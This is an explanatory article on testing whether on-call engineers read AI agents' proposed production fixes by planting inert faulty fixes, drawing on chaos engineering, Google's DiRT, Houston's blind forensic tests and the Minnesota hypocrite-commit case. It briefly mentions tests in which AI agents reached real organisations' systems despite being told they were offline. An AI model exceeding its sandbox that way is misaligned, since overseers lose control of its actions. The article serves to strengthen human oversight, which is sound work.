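# Showing on-call approvers deliberately faulty fixes that cannot run in production

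## What a planted faulty fix is, and how a production change gets approved

A planted faulty fix is a deliberately wrong repair that an organisation shows to one of its engineers as if it were real, to find out whether the engineer reads repairs before approving them. In software operations, the work of keeping websites, payment systems and other online services running, AI agents now diagnose faults and propose repairs, and in many organisations a person has to approve a repair before it touches the live system. The planted fix tests that person's attention, much as airports test baggage screeners by showing them images of weapons that are not in the bag. Unlike an image of a weapon, a proposed repair has a machine ready to carry it out, so whoever plants one has to make sure that it never runs.

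### Incidents, on-call engineers and fixes

Engineers call the live system that customers use "production", as opposed to the copies they use for development and testing. An incident is an unplanned event that stops a production service or makes it noticeably worse. Incidents happen at any hour, so team members take turns being on call, which means receiving alerts and responding to them. The on-call engineer's first job is usually to get the service working again, and a full explanation can come later. The action that restores the service is a remediation, or simply a fix (vendors often write "mitigation"). Common fixes are restarting a program, adding capacity, and rolling back, which means restoring the previous version of the software.

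An invented online shop has a checkout service that writes each order to a database. For each write, the service borrows a connection from a connection pool, a limited set of open lines between the service and the database. One evening the team deploys a new version of checkout with a bug that makes it borrow connections without returning them. Within minutes the pool is empty, and every customer who presses "pay" faces a long wait. The right fix is to roll back to the version that worked that afternoon.

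### One change, from proposal to verification

Even an urgent rollback normally goes through a change pipeline, whose steps are proposal, automatic checks, human approval, execution and verification.

The proposal states what to change, on which part of the system, why, and how to undo it. For the shop, it might read "return checkout to the previous version", with a graph showing that connections began to run out just after the deployment. Software then checks automatically, for instance, that the previous version still exists, that the proposer has permission to change checkout, and that nobody else is changing it. A good check fails closed, which means the change is blocked if the check is broken, missing or inconclusive.

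Then the proposal reaches the approver, the on-call engineer who accepts or rejects it. Automatic checks are good at catching malformed or forbidden changes but much worse at catching a valid change that is wrong for the situation, so catching those is most of the approver's job. The approver also has to judge the blast radius, the part of the system or the number of users that a failure could affect. Restarting one of forty checkout servers has a small blast radius, while changing the database behind all forty has a very large one.

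After the approver clicks, a separate program called the executor carries out the approved change. The executor holds the credentials (keys and passwords) that production accepts. The gap between the click and the executor's action is often less than a second, and a test of approvers depends heavily on what an organisation can do in that time. In the last stage, verification, a person or program checks the service again. For the shop, the pool should have free connections and payments should go through at their usual speed.

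### Where the AI agent sits

An AI operations agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes over some of these stages. Microsoft sells one called Azure SRE Agent, where SRE stands for "site reliability engineering", a common name for this kind of work. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* gives an example in which an alert at 3:47 in the morning reports high memory use on a production service. The agent acknowledges the alert and finds that memory use has been climbing for two hours and is now at 94%. It finds no recent deployment, but retrieves a record of an earlier incident that a restart resolved. It posts a proposal to restart the service, with this evidence and buttons labeled Approve and Deny. A person only has to click Approve, and the agent then restarts the service, finds memory use at 42%, and marks the incident as resolved.

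The agent immediately runs commands that only read information. Commands that modify something wait for approval in Review mode, while in Autonomous mode the agent runs them and reports afterwards. Some limits apply in both modes. For example, the agent never runs delete commands. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, only users with an administrator role for the agent can approve commands, and the approval buttons apply only to changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails and chat messages without approval unless the customer adds separate rules.

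A new agent starts in Review mode, but an incident response plan, which governs how the agent handles incoming incidents, defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. An organisation that wants to know whether its approvers read what they approve should therefore first confirm that its agent is set to request their approval.

If Microsoft's agent lacks permission to run a command, the button for approving the action changes to one for granting permissions. An administrator who presses it lets the agent try again with the administrator's own credentials, so the agent's lack of permission is not enough to make a planted faulty fix safe.

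The other product is AWS DevOps Agent, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS released it for general use on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026) and now markets it as AWS Ops Agent. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent starts investigating as soon as a ticketing or monitoring system reports an incident, then produces a root cause and a mitigation plan. At first, a person or another tool had to carry out the plan. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent gained "directed actions" on 25 August 2026, which are operations it performs on the customer's systems at an operator's request. Read-only actions are available by default, but the customer has to switch on those that create or modify anything.

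For each change, the agent presents the exact operation, the target and the steps to undo it, and AWS promises that nothing runs until someone approves. The agent checks beforehand that the action is safe to apply and confirms afterwards that it solved the problem. According to AWS's technical reference, *ApprovalAction*, the agent stops work while the service sends a request with identifiers for both the request and the paused operation. The reply returns those identifiers with the value APPROVED or REJECTED.

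Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature on a demonstration system within days of its release. Takayama first removed a firewall rule so that an application could not reach its database. The agent diagnosed the fault and wrote a plan, but could not execute it because restoring that kind of rule was not on AWS's list of supported operations. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. According to the AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, the customer gives the agent a role with broad permissions, but these only set the maximum access it can receive. Once an operator approves an action, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover that operation and those resources. The agent refuses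 some operations, including deletions, even with approval.

AWS also describes a setup where the approver sees code instead of a command. The agent's findings go to a coding tool, which writes the fix and opens a pull request (a request to merge a change into the software). Approving the pull request triggers deployment. AWS presents the pull request as the only step that involves a human.

### Why anyone would plant a faulty fix

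With either product, an organisation can make one person's decision the only human check between a machine's diagnosis and a change to production. The organisation would like to know how good that person's judgement is, but it mostly can't learn this from its ordinary records.

Microsoft advises new customers to start in Review mode, watch the recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous mode for whatever they always approve. This is reasonable if the approvers have been reading the recommendations. Until something breaks, though, the log can't show whether they have, because an engineer who presses Approve by reflex produces the same unbroken run of approvals with any agent as a careful engineer does with a reliable one.

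Waiting for a real mistake is slow. Suppose an approver sees twenty proposals a week and one in two hundred is bad. A bad one then turns up about every ten weeks. Even when the approver misses one, the result may look like a puzzling second outage rather than a failure to read.

There is reason to suspect that approvers stop reading closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company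 as the researchers, and the interviews were about writing software, not repairing it during an outage. An engineer woken at four in the morning probably wouldn't read more closely than these developers did, but the interviews can't confirm that.

An approver who reads the evidence behind a bad proposal would often find signs of the error, if failures in other settings are a guide. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using another AI model to annotate the records. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. These were benchmark tasks, so the figure does not transfer directly to operations.

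### Who recommends it, and what they leave out

Advice on supervising AI has recently begun to include planting known errors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) for the Australian government and published it on 10 August. It describes "oversight saturation", when agents act faster than their overseers can review. One remedy it recommends is to inject invented failures, known-bad outputs or replays of near misses into the approval stream and measure whether the overseers catch them. The tester knows the right answer to an invented case from the start. For a past case, someone first has to work out the right answer with enough time and resources, and the tester then compares it with what overseers catch under their normal load. The recommendation does not include a way to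 keep a known-bad output from running after an overseer approves it.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, September 2026) takes a security-testing approach and states that a high approval rate alone does not demonstrate informed oversight. Raftari proposes seeding prohibited or ambiguously scoped proposals in controlled evaluations and measuring correct rejections, decision time and the reviewer's workload. According to Raftari, reviewers also need a concise summary, a target they can verify, the power to reject or revise, and enough time. An engineer may miss a planted fix simply because the review screen presented it poorly.

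Raftari goes further than the Gradient Institute on containment, but in a way that does not help a live approval queue. The experiments would run in a testbed of simulated services with no connection to production or route to any uncontrolled public system, so a faulty proposal could not damage production. There is still reason for caution, because the study examines tests in which AI agents reached real organisations' systems. In the Anthropic cases, the prompt described an offline simulation, but the environment had live internet access.

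Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same kind of test, using what they call "canaries". They suggest that a missed canary could prompt a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results for other purposes. They do not say how to stop an approved canary either. No organisation appears to have published an account of showing planted faulty fixes to its own on-call engineers. Anyone who wants to do so has to borrow from related practices such as chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how it responds.

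### The planted fix at the shop

Suppose the shop's approval queue also holds a planted proposal (also called a probe), a faulty fix that looks like any other proposal. It contains a correct observation, that checkout is waiting for its database, and a recommendation to switch checkout to a replica. A replica is a second copy of a database that receives every change from the main one, normally within seconds. This replica is 40 minutes behind, and the proposal's evidence includes that figure.

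If the switch went ahead, checkout would be using a database that lacks the last 40 minutes of orders. At thirty orders a minute, that is 1,200 missing orders that customers have already paid for. New orders would go into the replica while the missing ones stayed in the main database, and someone would have to merge the two by hand. The switch also wouldn't fix the slowdown, because the bug is in the new version of checkout and would use up connections to the replica as well. The proposal is still plausible, because the symptom does appear at the database and an automatic check might confirm only that the replica exists and accepts connections. An attentive approver can reject it based on the 40-minute figure, or by noticing that the trouble began with a deployment.

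Before the proposal enters the queue, its author records it in the probe register, a restricted list of which proposals are fake, who planted them and when each one expires. Whether the approver accepts or rejects the proposal, a message called the reveal explains that it was a test. If the approver accepts it, it must also be stopped before it reaches the executor, a step called interception. Interception can fail, so the proposal should also be inert, meaning that it cannot change a production system even if every later safeguard fails.

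An escape is any effect outside the test, even if the executor runs nothing. For example, a colleague might read the proposal over the approver's shoulder, believe it and switch the database by hand. Interception could not prevent this. A single fault can also disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the interception step and the executor both recognise a planted fix by the same label, a software update that removes the label disables both.

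## Safety rules from chaos engineering and disaster drills

Large web companies have been deliberately breaking their own live systems since the early 2000s. An untested backup may not work, and the companies would rather find that out during working hours than in the middle of the night. They have learned how to limit the damage, partly from tests that went wrong, and an organisation that plants faulty fixes can copy many of their rules. Unlike a planted fix, which cannot run in production, a chaos experiment does break something.

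### GameDay at Amazon and Etsy

Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, created Amazon's GameDay exercises. He first told the whole company how large the coming exercise would be, such as the loss of a data centre. Teams usually had a few months to prepare, but they didn't know which data centre would go down or exactly when. Robbins's team then cut the power to a real one. Other parts of the scenario could be fictional. In one exercise, organisers posing as facilities staff phoned the operations team with updates on an imaginary fire.

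Other companies adopted the idea, including the online marketplace Etsy, where John Allspaw ran technical operations. Allspaw's *Fault Injection in Production* (2012) explains why testing on a copy of the system isn't enough. The copy always differs from production in some way, and nothing bad happens if it fails to recover, so the test can miss hidden assumptions.

In an Etsy GameDay, engineers imagined a failure, then built and tested safeguards to stop it from hurting the business, and only then caused it in production to confirm that it did no harm. Allspaw considered the first two steps the most valuable. Before testing a new payment system, the engineers wrote down how it should behave in each failure and which logs and graphs would confirm this. Support and product staff stood by during the test.

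Most of the expectations held. However, when the engineers blocked an outside fraud-detection service, some real customers' payments went through only after a 60-second wait, because nobody had set a shorter time limit. The problem was easy to fix, but it slowed down production despite the team's careful preparation.

### Small shares and automatic stops

Netflix created Chaos Monkey in 2010, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Introduces Chaos Engineering Framework and Recipes for Distributed Systems* (2025). The program shuts down randomly selected servers in the live system. Netflix ran it in the middle of the business day, with engineers standing by, so that the system would cope when a server failed at 3 am on a Sunday, according to a 2011 company post quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Continuous fault injection in production*.

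Netflix later built the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP), which controls much more precisely who is affected. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the service that stores the point where a viewer stopped watching a video. The hypothesis is that people can still watch videos when this service fails. ChAP makes the service fail for a randomly selected 1% of users and uses another 1% as a control group. Each group gets its own small set of servers. ChAP compares how many videos start successfully in the two groups.

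ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays from nine to five, when engineers are likely to be at work. Together, the experiments running at any one time can affect at most 5% of traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. None can run during a failover, when engineers are moving traffic away from a troubled region. ChAP stops an experiment automatically if it detects too much harm to customers. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data is typically five minutes old, so ChAP uses a separate program that reports successful and failed video starts every second.

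Errors are normally rare, so one malfunctioning device can make a whole group look unhealthy and trigger ChAP's automatic stop. The team had to raise the error threshold substantially to avoid these false stops, so a real problem has to get bigger before ChAP reacts. When an automatically generated experiment appeared to find a weakness, a team member checked that it was genuine, because false alarms would have made the service teams lose confidence in the tool.

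AWS sells a similar tool, AWS Fault Injection Service, which lets customers add an optional stop condition to an experiment. According to AWS, the customer first defines the steady state, meaning how the service performs when it is healthy, and then sets an alarm for when performance becomes unacceptable. If the alarm goes off, the experiment stops and nobody can resume it. The stop isn't always immediate, because the tool first completes any unfinished "post actions", according to AWS's *Stop an experiment*. A separate safety lever stops all experiments in an account and region.

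### Google's DiRT programme

Site reliability engineers at Google founded Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes it as an annual company-wide exercise that lasts several days. The organisers break live systems. They also keep key experts and leaders from taking part, to see whether everyone else can manage without them.

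In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the campus. A system that tracked business approvals switched to its backup, but all the critical approvers were at headquarters, out of reach, and they were also the people who could change who approved what. Another test ran a data centre on generators for so long that the staff had to buy more diesel without the usual approvers. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending process, so they found an employee who offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card. Under pressure, they had found a workaround that the organisers hadn't planned for, and the shop's engineer might do the same by switching the database by hand.

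Krishnan requires, at minimum, that technical staff from several parts of the company review each test and that each test have a plan to revert it. Specialists from other teams may know of dependencies that the test's author has missed. Running an untried test in an isolated copy of the system can limit the damage, but the copy may not behave like production.

Google exempts services from its disaster tests if it already knows they would fail. Krishnan calls this "prefailing" because the service has in effect already failed, and an outage would teach nobody anything. Services cannot pass in advance, however. Claburn (2013), in *Google Vs. Zombies*, reports that the number of exempt applications had been declining and that hardly any still needed an exemption.

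During the exercise, a command centre tracks every test in progress. Technical experts there can revert a test or repair the damage, while coordinators keep tests from conflicting. Even so, Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. It also took hundreds of people several days.

One test shut down the building that housed Google's paging system, which alerts on-call engineers, and pages piled up undelivered. When the organisers undid the test, engineers received thousands of pages at once and couldn't tell which were real, even though Google tried to make clear which pages belonged to an exercise.

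Google's *Emergency Response* describes another test that went wrong. Engineers planned to block access to one test database out of a hundred databases to find hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside Google lost access to key systems. The engineers aborted the test immediately, but their rollback failed because they had never tried the procedure in a test environment. They restored all access within an hour using another method that they had tested. Reviewers had examined the test thoroughly and thought its scope was small, but blocking 1% of the databases affected far more than 1% of the service. Google now requires engineers to test the rollback before such large tests.

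Later accounts emphasise protecting users. Under the rules in *Failure Is Not an Option* (Haney, 2015), real emergencies take priority over simulated ones, test messages carry clear labels, and external users feel no effect. *Too Big to Fail* (InfoQ, 2015) reports that Google halts a test if users start to notice the breakage. *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected* (Treynor, 2020) reports that by 2020 Google was running these tests on spare capacity and stopping them before it needed that capacity again. *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (Google, 2026) still describes DiRT as a mixture of real and fictitious outages that tests people and processes as well as software.

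### Rules for planted proposals

A planted proposal needs a written hypothesis, just as a chaos experiment does. The shop might predict that at least nine in ten approvers will notice the 40-minute delay and reject the switch to the replica. The proposal's author should decide beforehand how to count an approver who asks a question, or one who approves the switch and then cancels it. A second engineer should confirm that the proposal is wrong before anyone records a mistake against the approver, much as Netflix's team checked its findings.

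Google's exemption rule also applies here. If the approval screen hides the 40-minute figure behind three clicks, the shop already has a good idea why approvers might miss it. It should fix the screen before testing the approvers.

The blast radius of a planted proposal includes every person and program that can see it. The shop might allow only one planted proposal at a time, for one approver and one service, with an expiry time in the probe register. Google's database test is a reason to check that scope. If the approval queue copies new proposals into the incident chat, ten engineers may read a fake meant for one, and another program may pick it up from the chat.

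The abort condition has to cover the real incident as well as the test. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Resilience Expert Dives Deep into Chaos Engineering and Chaos Monkey* (2026) describes a "signal collision problem", in which a test and a real incident produce overlapping or conflicting symptoms. The team could withdraw the faulty fix if the outage gets worse, a second incident begins, anyone other than the approver starts discussing the fix, or the approver has spent two minutes on it. AWS lets customers run an experiment without a stop condition, but a system for planting faulty fixes should require one. The team should also rehearse the withdrawal, including the message to the approver, because Google's rollback failed when the engineers needed it.

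A named person should watch each test from the moment the proposal appears until the approver knows that it was fake. This person needs a way to reach the approver immediately and the authority to end the test without asking anyone. For a single proposal, this person replaces Google's command centre. Night tests therefore require someone besides the approver to be awake. Netflix avoided this problem by experimenting only during office hours, but daytime tests won't show an organisation how carefully its engineers read proposals at four in the morning.

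The programme should start small. Basiri told QCon SF, a software conference, in 2017 that Netflix injected failures into a few of its own devices before a larger experiment. DiRT's first tests had to be safe and cause no disruption, and Krishnan admits that some of them weren't very useful. Claburn describes a test that was too gentle to show anything: nobody noticed Google's attempt to simulate lost network data because it ran when there was almost no traffic. A small round of planted fixes may also show little. If ten approvers each see one and all ten reject it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), so a first round mostly tests the procedure.

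### Where the analogy fails

When Netflix makes a service fail for 1% of its users, those users receive real errors. Netflix accepts this because it can't see how the system responds to a fault without causing one. A deliberately faulty fix, however, tests the approver, and that test is over once the approver accepts or rejects it. Running the fix would cause damage and reveal almost nothing more about the approver, so it should never run.

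Traffic limits and automatic stops can't guarantee zero harm. An automatic stop reacts to harm that has already begun. Suppose the shop's switch to the replica did run, and the shop's monitoring data was five minutes old, like Netflix's ordinary data. At thirty orders a minute, checkout would have written 150 orders to the wrong database before the first reading arrived. Faster monitoring would reduce that number but couldn't bring it to zero, so the proposal has to be unable to run in production. The abort condition is still useful for protecting the approver and the response to the real incident.

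The other big difference is that the test observes a person. The closest precedent is a game called "Liar Liar". In *Chaos Engineering for People Systems* (2019), Rensin, who was a senior director of engineering at Google, describes running it at work. Once a month, a proctor picks a couple of team members and privately tells each one how often to lie that day, for instance in one answer out of five. The lies have to be plausible. The liars keep a list of them and tell everyone the truth the next day. The aim is to find out whether colleagues can check an answer or just have to trust the person who gave it.

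Rensin recommends that the liars add a disclaimer to their emails and chat messages warning that some of their answers will be wrong. Readers who see it will probably be more careful than usual, which makes the game safer but a worse measure of everyday attention. An on-call engineer would also need to learn that a database switch was a bad idea long before the next day. Rensin calls the game great fun and warns that it can spiral out of control, but gives no figures for how many lies people caught or how much harm the uncaught ones did.

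Allspaw warns that GameDay exercises aren't meant to show how engineers cope with time pressure and disorienting events, and thinks this has to be learned by studying real incidents. A planted fix in a real queue comes closer to those conditions than a scheduled drill does, but it only tests for mistakes its author thought of, so an approver who catches a stale replica may still miss other kinds of mistake.

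A planted fix also takes up attention, and capping the percentage of traffic doesn't limit that. The shop has one engineer on call, so a single fake can occupy the only person available to approve the real rollback. If the engineer spends four minutes on the fake while checkout is failing, the repair comes four minutes later for every customer, even though the fake never ran. The shop normally takes about 120 orders in that time.

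Measuring one person precisely makes this worse. An approver would have to reject 29 planted fixes in a row before the shop could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. At one a month, that would take nearly two and a half years, and sending them faster would put the whole burden on one engineer. Netflix faced a similar choice with rare devices, such as an unusual brand of television. Including more of those users in its experiments would have given clearer results, but Netflix was reluctant to expose them to more risk.

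The effect on trust is even harder to limit, because one fake can change how a whole team treats the queue. Netflix can end an experiment by turning the fault off, but the shop can't make its engineers forget that the queue sometimes contains fakes. Some may read proposals more carefully afterwards, which would help, but others may doubt a correct proposal and lose time confirming it during an outage. Engineers may also fear that their employer is collecting evidence against them, and Mitchell and colleagues' warning about surveillance suggests that this fear would be reasonable. Krishnan argues that drills work only if the organisation concentrates on fixing errors instead of reprimanding people. At Google, departments where earlier outages had led to a search for someone to blame were generally more reluctant to take part in DiRT.

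## Deciding where to run the test and getting consent

Where an organisation plants a faulty fix mostly determines how much it distracts approvers and damages their trust. From safest to most realistic, the options are a tabletop discussion, a copy of the approval console, the live queue on a quiet day, and the live queue during a small incident. The organisation should start with the safest and move on only if it still has a question that it can't answer there.

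### From a meeting room to a live incident

A tabletop exercise is a meeting in which engineers talk through an invented incident without touching any system. The organiser hands out the proposal to switch checkout to the replica and asks everyone to write down a decision before anyone speaks. The shop learns whether its engineers know that sending orders to a replica 40 minutes behind is dangerous. It also learns whether the proposal is a good test, which it isn't if half the room can defend the switch. The exercise takes an hour of several people's time and can hardly hurt production. But because the organiser asks everyone to study the proposal, the shop can't tell whether they would have read it unprompted.

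A copy of the approval console, with the same layout and buttons but no executor behind it, gets closer to real work. The shop fills it with proposals from past incidents. An engineer might review forty proposals in an hour, four of them fakes, so ten engineers would make forty decisions about fakes without delaying any real repairs. The shop can also compare two versions of the screen, for instance by putting the 40-minute figure on the first line for half of the engineers and behind three clicks for the rest.

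The engineers would still know it was a test, which can greatly affect how they perform. The US Centers for Disease Control compared how clinical laboratories did on announced tests and on fake samples disguised as ordinary work. Most of the laboratories scored perfectly on the announced tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. For the announced tests, laboratories had picked their most experienced staff, analysed the samples repeatedly, or sent them to another laboratory. An approver at a copied console can't do all of that, but can certainly take more time to read each fix.

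The shop should therefore treat the catch rate on the copy as an upper limit. If three in ten engineers miss the stale replica there, at least as many would probably miss it at work, and the shop can improve the screen or the training without putting fakes in the live queue. If everyone catches it, the shop still doesn't know how many would catch it during normal work. The copy also has to be disconnected from the live incident chat and paging system. A copied console could easily keep the original's connections to them, and people who aren't taking part would then see a fake.

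The shop can see whether approvers read proposals when they have no special reason to only if it runs the test in the live queue. The calmest time to do this is a weekday with no open incident and a second engineer at work. The fake proposal then has to be plausible on a quiet day. Nobody would propose moving checkout to another database while checkout is healthy. Instead, the shop might plant a proposal to save money by removing twenty of the forty checkout servers, with a graph showing that the evening rush needs thirty-five.

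People can spot fakes that differ from the real cases around them. In 2015 and 2016, the Dutch police mixed 21 mock comparisons of fired cartridge cases with 779 real cases. Examiners spotted three of the mocks because each of those requests combined cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual in real requests.

The live queue is connected to a working executor, so the team depends on the faulty fix being unable to run. A real incident can also begin while the approver is reading the faulty fix. A test on a quiet afternoon is weak evidence of how the same engineer reads proposals during an outage.

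For that, the shop would have to plant a fake fix during a minor incident, such as when product reviews have stopped loading but customers can still buy everything. This comes closest to the situation that worries the shop, but it is also where a fake can do the most harm. The fake's evidence has to plausibly fit a fault that engineers are still trying to understand, so it may send them after the wrong cause even if the approver rejects the fix.

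Running the test during an incident also delays the repair. Suppose the incident costs $5,000 a minute and the approver spends four minutes on the fake. If that delays the repair by four minutes, the test has cost $20,000. The real figure might be lower, since the approver may have been waiting for a restart anyway and some customers will come back later. It might be higher if the fake misleads other people. On a quiet afternoon, four minutes of an engineer's time costs about $7 at $100 an hour.

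The 29 correct rejections the shop needs to measure one approver would cost $580,000 during incidents like this one and about $200 on quiet afternoons.

The shop can use the same arithmetic to decide which incidents are minor enough. If it's willing to lose at most $500 per test and expects a fake fix to take four minutes, the incident can cost at most $125 a minute. A checkout failure would never qualify, though broken product reviews might. Many organisations could reasonably decide that no incident qualifies and run the tests only on quiet afternoons.

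### When to hold a fake back

Before a fake appears in the live queue, software should check that the moment and the person are suitable. It should check at the last second, because an engineer who was idle at ten o'clock may have three alerts to deal with at five past. The shop might start with these rules:

- No fake during a severe incident, or during any incident whose severity nobody has set yet. Incidents often look smaller at first than they turn out to be, so the shop also waits until the severity has stayed the same for 15 minutes.
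- No fake for an approver who is already handling several pages. The shop could allow one open page during a minor incident and none on a quiet day.
- No fake while a real proposal is waiting for the same approver.
- At most one fake per person per month, and none for anyone whom a page woke the night before or who is new to being on call.
- No fake for anyone who has opted out.

If the software can't read the list of incidents or the approver's pages, it should plant nothing.

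These rules make the results look better than they should, because they exclude severe outages and overloaded engineers, and people probably read least carefully in those conditions. I expect any team that follows the rules to do worse in those conditions than its record suggests.

The safer way to study a bad on-call night is to replay a severe outage on the copied console and send the engineers a stream of invented pages, though they will know it's an exercise.

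The monthly cap also limits what the shop can measure. Twelve decisions a year are far too few to judge one engineer, but ten engineers make 120 between them. If all 120 are correct, the team's miss rate on fakes of that kind is probably below 2.5%.

### Mock evidence in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), a crime laboratory in Texas that examines evidence for the city and other local agencies, has planted fake cases in its own workload since September 2015. It began with its toxicology section and later added others. Management authorised the programme, and a quality division separate from the laboratory sections runs it. *The Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the division had submitted 973 mock cases by the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised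 only 51 as tests.

The division works hard to make the cases look real. For a drunk-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, packs it in the kit that the police use, and invents a driver and an offence. It reserves a real police case number, and an officer agrees to be named on the request. The kit then passes through the police property room, where it gets the same kind of barcodes as real evidence.

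Analysts still noticed small clues that a case was a test. The handwriting on the forms was too neat, so the quality staff started filling them in with their non-dominant hands. One analyst quickly identified several mock samples because they were in the same rack and had nearly consecutive case numbers. A fingerprint specialist recognised another test because the prints on a crowbar were where nobody would hold it. Engineers would notice similar clues, such as a fake fix that always arrives on the first Monday of the month.

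The analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases are fake. Before it began, the quality division explained its aims and promised to treat any problem that came up like any other quality problem. Peter Stout, the laboratory's director, also made a standing bet with the staff. An analyst who reports a case as fake gets a $10 gift card if right and owes Stout a dollar if wrong. Stout gave out about a dozen cards in the first four years, and the quality division used the winners' explanations to improve later fakes.

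The bet made the programme popular, but it would be risky in an approval queue. Hunting for fakes during an outage takes an engineer's time away from the repair, and dismissing a real proposal as a fake may prolong the outage. The shop could offer the reward only to approvers who had already rejected the fake for the right reason.

Mock evidence could damage the databases that police use to connect crimes. Fired cartridge cases normally go into a national ballistics database, and examiners would notice one that had no entry. The firearms manager makes the fakes with guns that have no history there, so that an invented crime can't match a real one. For fingerprints, the county sheriff's office lets the laboratory add five records under invented names to a regional database and removes them before the next five go in. By 2019, the laboratory had not managed to agree on a similar procedure for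 the state and national DNA databases. When it extended the programme to its biology section in 2016, it tested only the screening stage, where analysts check whether an item carries any biological material.

The quality division checks the results of mock cases against the expected answers. The officers named on the requests know about the arrangement, so a report on an invented crime shouldn't reach a detective who might act on it. The shop would need similar precautions for its incident tickets and change statistics. It would also have to keep fakes out of the history that its AI agent searches, or the agent might find the replica switch there and recommend it as a real fix.

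The 901 satisfactory results are less conclusive than they look. Toxicology accounts for 381 of them and firearms for only 25, and 25 correct results are compatible with an error rate of 11%. The analysts supported the programme, but none of them had failed a test by the end of 2018, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to a failure, and the laboratory had never had to keep its promise about mistakes. An hour spent on a fake also does much less harm in Houston's laboratory than during an outage, when customers are losing money by the minute.

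### Faulty patches for Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota ran a similar test on the maintainers of the Linux kernel without asking them. The kernel is the core of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. Developers change it by emailing patches (proposed changes to the code) to the maintainers, who review them. The researchers wanted to find out whether someone could hide a security hole in a small repair. They called such patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change that has gone into the code).

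*Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) describes how the researchers looked for places in the kernel where a vulnerability lacked only one condition. They found three real but minor bugs nearby in the logic and wrote a fix for each, changing fewer than five lines, that supplied the missing condition. They sent the fixes from an anonymous email account. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and sent a correct fix they had already prepared.

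That email was the only planned way to stop an approved patch. It would have failed if a maintainer had applied the patch before reading the email, or if someone else had copied the patch from the public mailing list. Wu and Lu later checked several versions of Linux and found none of the faulty patches. In a change pipeline, the executor would usually have applied the approved fix before such an email arrived.

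Accounts differ on what the maintainers did. *An update on the UMN affair* (Corbet, 2021), published by the Linux news site LWN, gives the fullest count of the patches, which destinyland quotes in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The researchers sent five patches under two false identities. One was an ordinary bug fix sent from the wrong account by mistake. Another was valid because the bug they meant to include turned out not to be a bug. The other three contained real bugs.

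Wu and Lu's description suggests that maintainers had approved all three before the warning arrived, but Corbet found that maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because of the bug. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four test patches, excluding the accidental one, and also reports that none got past review.

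A maintainer who rejects a patch for another reason hasn't caught the bug, so counting every rejection would overstate how many bugs reviewers catch. Similarly, an engineer at the shop might reject the replica switch because they generally dislike changing databases at night. The shop should ask approvers for a one-line reason and count a catch only if the reason matches the fault.

The researchers also marked at least one reviewer wrongly, according to that reviewer. error27 (2021), in *Looking back at the UMN episode*, recalls being blamed for missing a "use after free", an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. The reviewer replied that there was no error because another part of the program was still holding on to the memory, but the researchers didn't change their minds. In Houston, an analyst found both cocaine and methamphetamine in a mock sample that should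 have contained only cocaine. Further tests proved the analyst right, and the quality division had most likely contaminated the sample. The risk of such mistakes in the testers' own answers is a good reason to have a second engineer check every planted fix.

### The ban and the re-review

Criticism began in late 2020, when Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. Sarah Jamie Lewis and other security researchers wrote to the conference that had accepted the paper. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that the experiment used developers as human subjects. Wu and Lu hadn't asked the university's ethics board for a review beforehand because they thought they were studying a process and not people. The board reviewed the study afterwards and exempted it on the same grounds.

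In April 2021, another Minnesota developer made an honest mistake, posting a bad patch based on the output of an experimental bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, mistook it for another test and banned the university from contributing. Edge (2021) reports in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that Kroah-Hartman prepared to remove 190 earlier changes from university addresses, listed 68 more that needed a manual check, and told maintainers to reject new ones by default. Kernel developer James Morris explained that they had to audit everything because, after an experiment that relied on deception, they couldn't take the group's word for how far it went.

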